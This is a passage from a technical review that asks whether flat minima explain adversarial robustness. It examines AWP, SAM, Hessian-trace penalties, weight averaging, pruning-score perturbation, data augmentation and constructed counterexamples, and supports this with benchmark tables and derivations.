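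where $\rho$ is now the robust error on the training set and KL measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a prior distribution chosen before training. They argue that AWP controls the first term because a worst-case perturbation raises the error at least as much as an average one. But the bound concerns random noise, so it would justify training with random noise at least as well, and that failed in their own experiments. The second term is also enormous. If the prior is centred at zero and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the noise, KL is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Noise in $p$ dimensions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt p$, and setting this equal to AWP's radius $\gamma\|w\|$ gives $\mathrm{KL}=p/2\gamma^2$. With 11 million weights and $\gamma=0.005$, KL is about $2\times10^{11}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this puts the bound above 8,000, although no error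 rate can exceed 1. Bringing the second term below 1 would require noise more than 40 times as long as the weight vector.

### Perturbing the weights only for well-fitted images

Yu and colleagues investigated which training images account for AWP's effect. They grouped attacked images by loss and chose the weight perturbation to raise the loss on one group only. Using low-loss images was enough to stop robust overfitting, while using high-loss images did not stop it and made the network less robust.

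They built a method called robust weight perturbation on this result. It perturbs the weights in up to ten steps that raise the loss, and each step uses only the images whose loss is still below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct class. The perturbation stops once every image in the batch is above the threshold. The weight update then uses all the images, as in AWP.

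With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 55.54% with AWP to 58.55%. AutoAttack gives a less impressive picture. For a wide residual network with plain adversarial training, Yu and colleagues report the following accuracies:

| Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.52% | 55.47% | 52.18% |
| With AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 53.63% |
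| With robust weight perturbation | 86.86% | 62.87% | 54.61% |

The advantage over AWP was 4.3 points under PGD but only 1.0 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from images for which PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example. Under AutoAttack, the advantage was 1.9 points with TRADES and 0.6 with RST.

Yu and colleagues conclude that resistance to weight perturbations does not itself make a network robust to adversarial inputs, and that AWP helps mainly by preventing overfitting. Their method supports a related explanation, because it perturbs the weights until the loss on every image reaches a threshold, so training no longer rewards a very close fit to the attacked images. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, how closely a network fitted those images predicted the robust generalization gap much better than flatness did. But Yu and colleagues did not measure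 their networks' sharpness, so they did not directly test whether flatness also contributes.

### Averaging weights and smoothing outputs

Weight averaging needs no perturbation at all. During training, it maintains a second copy of the weights, $\bar w$, which it updates after each step:

$$\bar w\leftarrow0.995\,\bar w+0.005\,w.$$

The averaged copy makes the final predictions. With these constants, it mainly reflects the last few hundred steps.

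In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of previously trained networks. They describe averaging as smoothing the weights and distillation as smoothing the logits. The combination reduced robust overfitting and gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping. They tested the methods on five image datasets, and used adversarial examples made for other networks to check that the gains did not come merely from weakening gradient attacks.

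It is less clear that these gains come from flatness. SGD noise scatters the weights around the bottom of a valley, and their average lies closer to the bottom than a typical point does. In a quadratic valley the curvature is the same everywhere, so averaging lowers the loss without finding a flatter region. Distillation also makes the outputs less confident, which by itself can lower measured sharpness.

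### Penalizing the trace of the Hessian

AWP limits the rise in robust loss along one direction in weight space at each step. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, instead penalize the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. They describe AWP as only loosely connected to its PAC-Bayes bound, and start from a version of the bound without the square root. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma_0^2$, minimizing it approximately amounts to minimizing

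$$\rho(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\rho$ is the robust training loss, $H$ is its Hessian and $\beta$ is a constant usually proportional to the number of training examples. The weight-curvature index of Xu and Zhang combines the same two ingredients, the weight norm and the trace.

Computing the Hessian's trace for a whole network at every step would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues penalize only the last layer's trace. For an attacked image, this trace is the norm-times-trace proxy of Walter and colleagues without the factor $\|W\|^2$, so it depends only on the length of the feature vector and the network's uncertainty. In a three-layer network trained on 500 two-dimensional points, penalizing the last layer eventually reduced the trace of the full Hessian almost as much as penalizing every layer. Wang and colleagues also prove that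 the curvature in each layer bounds the curvature in the layer before it, up to a factor that depends on the weights between them.

They compared the penalty with weight averaging and AWP in vision transformers pretrained on a large image dataset. ViT-B16 and ViT-L16 are medium and large versions of the same design. The table gives robust accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, at radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

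| Training | CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 | ImageNet, ViT-L16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60.8% | 39.0% | 44.1% |
| With weight averaging | 61.7% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| With AWP | 62.4% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| With Hessian-trace penalty | 61.7% | 42.2% | 48.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the three methods differ by at most 0.7 points, which is not significant because each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. On ImageNet, the trace penalty gave a clear improvement, while AWP and weight averaging barely helped the larger network. In other experiments, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of the larger ImageNet network by 3.6 points with TRADES, but lowered that of a hybrid convolutional and transformer network on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points with plain adversarial training.

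The trace penalty also added little overhead. When Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L16 on CIFAR-10 with two graphics cards, each card processed 5.5 images per second without any of these methods, 5.2 with the penalty and 3.7 with AWP. AWP also used 36% more memory. AWP's overhead can therefore be much larger than the 8% measured on a small residual network.

These results are clearer evidence that the penalty helps than that flatness does. As with the proxy, greater confidence reduces the trace even when the prediction is wrong. Shrinking the features and enlarging the last layer's weights to compensate also reduces it, although the penalty on $\|w\|^2$ discourages this.

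The theory also has a gap, because its second-order approximation may be inaccurate for noise as large as it assumes. Wang and colleagues set $\sigma_0^2$ to the variance of the initial weights, so the noise is about as long as the initial weight vector. In the AWP experiments, random noise of that relative size raised the robust loss sharply.

### Flatness in the scores used for pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by setting most of its weights to zero. Some methods that try to preserve robustness score every weight by importance, keep the highest-scoring weights, and adjust the scores to reduce the robust loss. A small change in the scores can change which weights they keep.

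*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies AWP's procedure to these scores. Each step moves the scores in the direction that increases the loss, by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's score norm, then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original scores. After choosing which weights to keep, S2AP trains them with ordinary AWP.

On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of 24 combinations of network, pruning method and share of weights removed, mostly by about one point or less. For a ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed by the HARP pruning method, accuracy rose from 48.86% to 50.10%. The results on SVHN were more erratic. For one wide residual network and pruning method, accuracy rose from 31.24% to 42.43% with 99% of the weights removed, but fell from 43.99% to 38.89% with 95% removed.

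The final training also used AWP, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of flattening the loss with respect to the scores. Piras and colleagues also tested the pruned networks before that training. Perturbing the scores improved robust accuracy in 39 of 48 cases across CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Most of the gains were small, but a heavily pruned VGG-16, an older convolutional network, improved from 24.22% to 36.41%.

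The choice of retained weights also became more stable during pruning, and the robust loss rose less when an attack perturbed the final scores. The method extends the idea behind AWP to pruning scores, but these results are not direct evidence about flatness in weight space. The scores affect the network only by determining which weights remain, so two networks with the same retained weights can have different sharpness in their scores.

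### What the most robust classifiers use

When AWP appeared in 2020, it set the record on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without additional data, but later networks have far surpassed it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 75 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the newest from 2024. The two networks from the original AWP experiments rank 32nd and 55th, with robust accuracies of 60.04% and 56.17%. The top network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

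The list gives each network's architecture but not its full training method, so we can't tell from it whether the leaders use AWP or weight averaging. Weight averaging was part of the work that led to them. Wang and colleagues credit the 2021 paper *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* with showing that it helps adversarial training. A network from that paper ranks 12th, with 66.10%.

The list is more informative about data and scale, because several papers contributed more than one network. Each row below compares networks from the same paper, except the last, which compares RST with and without AWP. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier.

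| Change | Networks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additional images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Larger network, no additional images | WideResNet-34-20 → 70-16 | 56.82% → 57.14% |
| Larger network, additional images | WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 62.76% → 65.87% |
| Larger network, 100 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 63.38% → 66.10% |
| Larger network, images from a better generator | WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 67.31% → 70.69% |
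| AWP, additional images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% → 60.04% |

Additional images gave the largest gain, 8.7 points with the architecture unchanged. A larger network added about three points with extra data but almost nothing without it. Better generated images also seem to help. With a WideResNet-28-10, the 2023 paper in the fifth row scored 3.9 points higher than the 2021 paper in the fourth, although other training details may also have differed. Each of these gains is several times larger than AWP's half a point in the last row. A small PreAct ResNet-18 trained on generated images reached 58.50%, more than the much larger AWP network trained without additional data.

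These comparisons show that data and scale account for much of the progress since AWP, and that the benefit of a larger network depends on having enough data. They don't show exactly how much data, size and training method each contribute to the leader's 73.71%. More data might also flatten the robust loss, as it did in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, but the ranking doesn't include sharpness measurements.

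*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 improved with network and dataset size but was projected to level off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that people also misclassify. Low-quality generated images limit the gains from scale.

Recent work continues to focus on generated data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 classifiers on up to 50 million images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It also uses the diffusion models' internal representations as an additional training signal, which improved both clean and robust accuracy. By contrast, some methods designed to prevent robust overfitting reportedly reduce clean accuracy when training already includes generated images.

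Additional data accounts for less of the progress on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which is much smaller. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 robust ImageNet classifiers, 29 of which use no additional training data. Their robust accuracies at radius 4/255 range from 26% to 64%, so differences in architecture, scale and training method must account for most of the spread.

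## Flatness training without adversarial examples

AWP flattens the robust loss, so its results concern claim (b). To test claim (a), that flatness of the clean loss makes a network robust, we can flatten that loss during training and then attack the trained network. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) suits this test because it perturbs the weights but not the training inputs.

### The SAM update

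SAM updates the weights in much the same way as AWP, but on unmodified images. It moves the weights $w$ a fixed distance $\rho$ along the gradient $g$ of the clean loss $L$, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\nu=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\nu).$$

For small $\rho$, the gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately

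$$\nabla L(w+\nu)\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The second term is the gradient of $\rho\|g\|$, so SAM, like AWP, penalizes large weight gradients. Each step takes two gradient computations, twice as many as ordinary training but far fewer than adversarial training.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) never trains on adversarial images, so any extra robustness must come from how it updates the weights. Flatness may not be the cause, because SAM also changes other properties of the network.

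### Results under AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks for 100 passes through the data and attacked them with AutoAttack, allowing a Euclidean change of up to 32/255. They obtained the following accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
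| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robust accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 14 points on CIFAR-100, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with $\rho=0.5$, robust accuracy reached 30.1% and clean accuracy was 77.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 2.5% to 10.4%. Adversarially trained models were far more robust in every case but less accurate on clean images.

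The published tables give two different robust accuracies under AutoAttack for the same CIFAR-10 network with $\rho=0.3$, 47.8% and 57.8%. The lower figure is more plausible, because ordinary PGD already reduced accuracy to 53.5% and AutoAttack should be at least as strong.

The size of SAM's benefit also depends on the baseline optimizer and the architecture. Zhang and colleagues open with the CIFAR-100 improvement from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from Adam. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD raised robust accuracy by 17.8 points, about as much as switching from SGD to SAM. SAM gained 11.9 points over SGD on the small residual network but only 2.4 on a wide one and 2.9 on a vision transformer. The small network's SAM figure matches the one for $\rho=0.1$, so the architecture comparison probably used that value, and a larger $\rho$ might have helped the other two more.

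### How small the attacks were

A Euclidean radius of 32/255 is about 0.125 when colour values run from 0 to 1. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.6/255. The standard $\ell_\infty$ attack with radius 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, nearly 14 times as far.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop version of the same research, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) measured robustness to ten-step PGD attacks at two $\ell_\infty$ radii. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies.

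| Training | Clean | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ radius 4/255 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 81.3% |

Doubling the attack radius reduced SAM's advantage from 16.5 to 6.7 points. A change of 1/255 fooled the ordinarily trained network on most images, while the SAM-trained network required a slightly larger change on most images. SAM therefore left many images a little farther from the decision boundary, but still much closer than 8/255.

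The third row also weakens the case for SAM as a substitute for adversarial training. Both papers recommend SAM when clean accuracy matters most, but on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at a very small radius had almost the same clean accuracy as SAM and was much more robust. The trade-off is larger on CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues' network trained at that radius had 74.3% clean and 57.9% robust accuracy, compared with 77.8% and 30.1% for SAM at $\rho=0.5$. Adversarial training also takes several times as much compute as SAM.

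Independent tests of SAM at 8/255 are scarce. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) reports a robust error on CIFAR-10 of 10.3% with SGD and 9.9% with SAM, under a combination of four attacks. These figures imply a robust accuracy of almost 90% even with SGD, far above the leading network on RobustBench. The paper describes 8/255 as a step size, so its attacks may not match the standard ones. The 0.4-point difference is weak evidence either way.

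Measurements by Yoo and Yoon suggest a possible reason why SAM might help only against small attacks. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the singular values in their bound imply that an input change of length $\gamma$ has the same first-order effect as some weight change no longer than about $3\gamma$. This upper limit is 0.37 for the Euclidean radius of 0.125, which is within the range of $\rho$ that Zhang and colleagues used. For an input change of length 1.74, the limit is more than 5, over ten times their largest $\rho$. The comparison is approximate because the networks differed and SAM applies one weight change to a whole batch, while an attacker perturbs each image separately.

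### One strong feature and many weak ones

Besides the linear-layer identity, Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's robustness with a model in which each input has one strong feature and $n$ weak ones. The strong feature $x_1$ equals the correct label $y=\pm1$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Here $\eta$ is a small positive number, not the learning rate. A small attack cannot change the sign of $x_1$, but it can push all the weak features towards the wrong class.

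The classifier is linear. We can give every weak feature a weight of 1 and the strong feature a weight of $w_1$. The *robust-feature weight* $W_R=w_1/n$ is then the strong feature's weight divided by the total weight of the weak ones.

In log-odds, the strong feature provides evidence of size $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and a weak feature with value $x_i$ provides $2\eta x_i$. Dividing both by $2\eta$ gives the most accurate classifier, for which

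$$W_R^{\text{standard}}=\frac{1}{2n\eta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An attack with radius $\epsilon<\eta$ reduces the mean of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$ in the direction of the correct label. The best classifier under attack therefore has

$$W_R^{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{1}{2n(\eta-\epsilon)}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, let $p=0.9$, $\eta=0.1$ and $n=100$. Ordinary training gives $w_1\approx11.0$, and adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.05$ doubles this to 22.0. Accuracy under attack rises from 87.8% to 90.1%, while clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1%.

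For SAM, Zhang and colleagues perturb only $w_1$, by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. The best choice has the same accuracy at $w_1-\epsilon$ and $w_1+\epsilon$. Near its peak, accuracy falls quadratically and by the same amount on both sides, so the quadratic term does not favour a larger or smaller $w_1$. Only the cubic term does, because it makes accuracy fall slightly more slowly above the peak. This moves the best $w_1$ upwards by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. The published result is

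$$W_R^{\text{SAM}}\approx W_R^{\text{standard}}\left(1+\tfrac23\epsilon^2\right),$$

but the proof drops a factor of $1/(2n)$ from an exponent. With the factor restored, the coefficient is $1/(3n)$ instead of $2/3$. The gain is still second order, but 200 times smaller when $n=100$. A SAM perturbation of 1 then raises $w_1$ by only 0.04 and accuracy under attack by about 0.02 points. Adversarial training would have the same effect with an attack radius of just 0.0003.

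Even this small gain depends on holding the weak features' weights constant. Multiplying all weights by 1,000 changes no prediction but makes a perturbation of fixed length 1,000 times smaller relative to the weights. If SAM could perturb and rescale all the weights, it could bring its worst-case error arbitrarily close to the minimum by scaling up the ordinary solution, without relying more on the strong feature.

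### What a linear model cannot show

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not carry over directly to deeper networks. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) shows how much depth can matter. It studies SAM and gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using logistic loss on data that a linear classifier can separate. For a linear model, both methods approach the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, so SAM eventually makes no difference to robustness.

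With two layers, the methods can behave differently even when the network is just a product of two weights for each input coordinate. Moon and colleagues train such a network on a single example with input $(1,2)$. Under gradient descent, the network relies increasingly on the second, larger coordinate. Under SAM, from some starting points, it relies on the first coordinate early in training and only later on the second. Under a version of SAM that limits the perturbation of each weight separately, it can end up relying on the first coordinate permanently.

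In this example, SAM's preference would make the network less robust. An attacker can flip the prediction by changing the first coordinate by 1 if the network uses only that coordinate, but must change the second by 2 if the network uses only the second. Adding a layer can therefore create an effect that a linear model lacks and that does not necessarily improve robustness.

### Is flatness the cause?

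The AutoAttack results make it less likely that SAM only seems more robust because it weakens the gradients that attacks follow, since AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone. SAM also raised accuracy under Pixle, a gradient-free attack that rearranges pixels, but only from 10.0% to about 14%.

*Going Further* (2023) created adversarial examples using networks trained with SGD or SAM and tested them on different networks. Examples from SAM-trained networks fooled the other networks more often, particularly when SAM had used an unusually large $\rho$. If SAM only made gradients uninformative, these examples would probably have fooled other networks less often.

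Larger margins are a better description of what happened, provided we measure them as distances in input space, which rescaling the logits cannot change. But greater distance from the decision boundary is what robustness means, so we cannot infer from it whether flatness or something else made the network robust.

Smaller weights and features are one possible cause. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) found that SAM greatly shrank the last layer's weights and input features in a ResNet-18. They explain this with a two-layer linear network $f(x)=\langle v,z\rangle$, where $z=Wx$ are the features and $y=\pm1$ is the label, and a version of SAM that perturbs the weights separately for each example. SAM first perturbs the weights to increase the loss, which changes $v$ by a multiple of $-yz$. When SAM then computes the gradient for $W$, this change adds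 a term that shrinks $z$. Similarly, the perturbation of $W$ adds a term to the gradient for $v$ that shrinks $v$.

With 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, SAM's best test accuracy was 17 points higher than SGD's. Penalizing the sizes of $v$ and $z$ gave SGD much of this benefit. Baek and colleagues conclude that SAM's resistance to wrong labels may come from the path training takes, not from the sharpness of the final solution. They did not attack their networks, but attacking SGD networks trained with the same penalties would help show whether the smaller norms also explain SAM's adversarial robustness. Merely scaling down the last layer would not make a network more robust, but smaller features could mean that the feature extractor amplifies input changes less.

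Results for adaptive SAM (ASAM) are also hard to explain by flatness alone. ASAM scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size, which corrects for neuron rescaling and makes it a more meaningful test of flatness than plain SAM. Yet Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracies of only 39.9% to 44.2% for ASAM on CIFAR-10, with $\rho$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Plain SAM reached 47.8% at $\rho=0.3$ (the lower published figure) and 58.4% at $\rho=0.5$.

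However, the same $\rho$ can produce perturbations of different sizes in the two methods. If every weight had size 0.01, ASAM's perturbation would be 100 times shorter than SAM's for equal $\rho$. *Going Further* tuned $\rho$ to make attacks transfer well and chose 0.3 for SAM and 4 for a variant that includes ASAM. ASAM might therefore have done better with a larger $\rho$. Zhang and colleagues did not report the sharpness of their finished networks, so we cannot compare the methods at equal flatness.

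### Common corruptions

Common corruptions are changes such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression that aren't designed to mislead a particular network. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images altered in these ways. SAM had a lower average accuracy than SGD (32.6% versus 34.9%), while ASAM reached 36.7% and efficient SAM (ESAM), a faster variant, reached 36.3%.

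These figures are probably unreliable. In the same test, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 84.5% of clean images but only 16.1% after a change in brightness. Yoo and Yoon, by contrast, found that adversarial training reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 24.1%.

Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, tested networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption. Training a ResNet-18 with SAM instead of SGD raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.5% to 49.9% on CIFAR-100-C. SAM also helped two wide residual networks on both datasets. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021), SAM raised the accuracy of a hybrid convolutional and transformer network from 53.4% to 57.2% on corrupted ImageNet images and from 79.8% to 81.0% on clean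 ones. SAM therefore seems to make networks modestly more robust to common corruptions, but these results do not show that it makes them robust to deliberate attacks.

### Flat minima from data augmentation

Yoo and Yoon argue that data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) leads to flatter minima. They assume that the altered copies can fall anywhere within some distance of each original and that the network reaches zero loss on all such copies. With a continuous loss, these assumptions already make the network robust within that distance, so in their argument flatness is a result of robustness to input changes, not its cause.

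They then derive a bound on the error on altered test data, but it is too loose to explain robustness to attacks. One term grows with the number of weights. For 2 million weights and 50,000 images, it exceeds 5 even under favourable assumptions, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Another term measures how much the distribution of the altered images differs from that of the originals, and flatness does not reduce it.

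Their experiments are more useful. They trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with and without five kinds of augmentation. AugMix and PixMix blend additional images into the original, RandAugment combines standard distortions, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use neural networks to change an image's appearance. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table. The flatness measure is the average loss after adding random noise to the weights.

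| Augmentation | Loss with weight noise | Clean error | Corruption error | Error under Euclidean attack, radius 0.5 | Error under $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 1.01 | 9.8% | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 4.4% | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 4.2% | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
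| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 19.1% | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 1.14 | 9.4% | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The three flattest networks were much better on corrupted images and somewhat better under the Euclidean attack. But their error rate on clean images was also over five points lower, which could account for much of the smaller improvement under attack. The Euclidean attack was weak because it took 20 steps of length 0.0125, so it could move an image at most 0.25 from its starting point, half the allowed radius. Under the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack, all the networks failed almost completely, and the three flattest did slightly worse than the baseline.

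On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix and PixMix increased flatness but reduced robustness, even under a Euclidean attack. AugMix reduced the loss with weight noise from 1.91 to 1.10 but increased the error under attack from 57.9% to 61.1%. PixMix reduced the loss to 1.05 but increased the error to 63.6%.

Yoo and Yoon also tried adversarial training with a single-step attack on CIFAR-10. The resulting network had a higher loss with weight noise than the baseline (1.25 compared with 1.01) but a lower error under the $\ell_\infty$ attack (94.6%). Adding AugMix reduced the loss with weight noise to 0.58 but raised the error under attack to 98.4%. In both comparisons, the network with the flatter clean loss was less robust to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, although none of these networks was very robust.

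### Language models

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used two attacks that search for combinations of word replacements that change the model's answer. PSO uses a particle swarm, in which many candidates move towards the best ones found so far. IGA uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates. For comparison, they added adversarial examples from one attack at a time to the training data.

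| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success rate | IGA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| With IGA examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| With PSO examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |

SAM made both attacks less successful without reducing clean accuracy, whereas each set of adversarial examples helped mainly against the attack that produced it. SAM compares better here than it did on images, but IGA still succeeded about three quarters of the time. Adding a fixed set of adversarial examples is also weaker than adversarial training that creates new attacks as the network changes. The experiment covers one small classifier and does not show whether SAM would help a large chat model resist harmful prompts.

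Fan and colleagues (2025) applied SAM to unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a language model. Someone with access to the weights can often restore that knowledge by briefly fine-tuning the model. SAM can make this harder by training the model to keep the knowledge suppressed when its weights change slightly. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this use of SAM does not depend on flatness also protecting against changes to the input.

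## Constructed cases and rescaling tests where the two come apart

Trained networks usually differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely isolates what flatness contributes to robustness. In a constructed case, we can change either flatness or robustness and hold the other fixed.

### Two models with equal flatness

Suppose a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ is trained with squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ on a single example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,100)$ both fit it exactly. The Hessian is $xx^\top$ for any weights, so the loss is equally flat at both solutions. Adding 0.01 to the second coordinate of the input leaves the first model's output at 1 but raises the second's to 2.

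The trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian are the same for both models. Relative sharpness, $\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, differs because it includes the size of the weights. It is 1 for the first model and 10,001 for the second. Worst-case sharpness also differs if the weight perturbation can be up to 1% of the weight norm, since the loss then rises by 0.00005 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. But scaling each weight's perturbation by that weight's own magnitude gives the same sharpness for both, because only the first weight affects the training loss and it equals 1 in both models.

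The same calculation applies to a ReLU network with one output and a fully connected first layer. Let $w_s$ be row $s$ of the first layer's weights and $g_s$ the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's weighted sum. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the output is linear in these weights, so each Hessian block is $\ell''(f)\,g_sg_{s'}\,xx^\top$. For one example, the relative sharpness of the first layer is therefore

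$$\kappa=\ell''(f)\,\|x\|^2\sum_{s,s'}g_sg_{s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle=\ell''(f)\,\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla_xf\|^2.$$

Ma and Ying's inequality only bounds the input gradient, whereas this formula contains the exact gradient, multiplied by $\ell''(f)$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. That factor is always 1 for the squared loss, but under cross-entropy it shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

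### Directions outside the data

In the linear example, the second input coordinate is always zero in training, so gradient descent never changes the second weight, and a weight that starts at 100 stays there. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a similar effect makes two-layer networks vulnerable when their training data lie in a linear subspace. They train only the first layer. Every update to a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

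Suppose that inputs have $d$ coordinates, $\ell$ dimensions lie outside the subspace, and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at some input in the subspace. With standard initialization, the part of the input gradient that points outside the subspace very probably has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

If half the neurons are active and the subspace has half the dimensions, this is 0.35. An input with coordinates of around 1 has a length of about $\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions a perturbation that is small relative to the input can change the output substantially. When $\ell$ is much larger than the number of neurons, Melamed and colleagues also find one direction that works for every input in the subspace, with only the sign and size of the perturbation depending on the input.

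Flatness cannot reveal this weakness. The perpendicular weights do not affect the network's output for inputs in the subspace, so setting them to zero would remove the vulnerability outside the subspace without changing the training loss or its Hessian. Relative sharpness would fall in the first layer. It would stay the same in the last layer because the features of the training inputs would not change.

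Smaller initial weights and an L2 penalty both reduce the problem. The penalty shrinks the perpendicular weights at every step, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, they would fall to about 14% of their initial size after 40,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere and images of handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. PGD needed larger perturbations to change these networks' predictions, but attacks restricted to the data's subspace were almost as effective as before.

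Real images fit this theory only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% still lets training adjust the other weights, so the theorem does not apply directly.

### Rescaling the logits

Relative sharpness is sensitive to the large weight in the linear example, but rescaling the logits can make it misleading. Take two classes under cross-entropy, and let $f$ be the correct class's logit minus the other, with value 2 at some input. Multiplying both logits by $s$ multiplies the gradient of $f$ by $s$, and the curvature of the loss becomes $p(1-p)$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-2s})$ is the probability of the correct class. Relative sharpness is therefore proportional to $s^2p(1-p)$.

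| Scale $s$ | Logit difference | Probability of the correct class | $s^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.110 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.071 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0011 |

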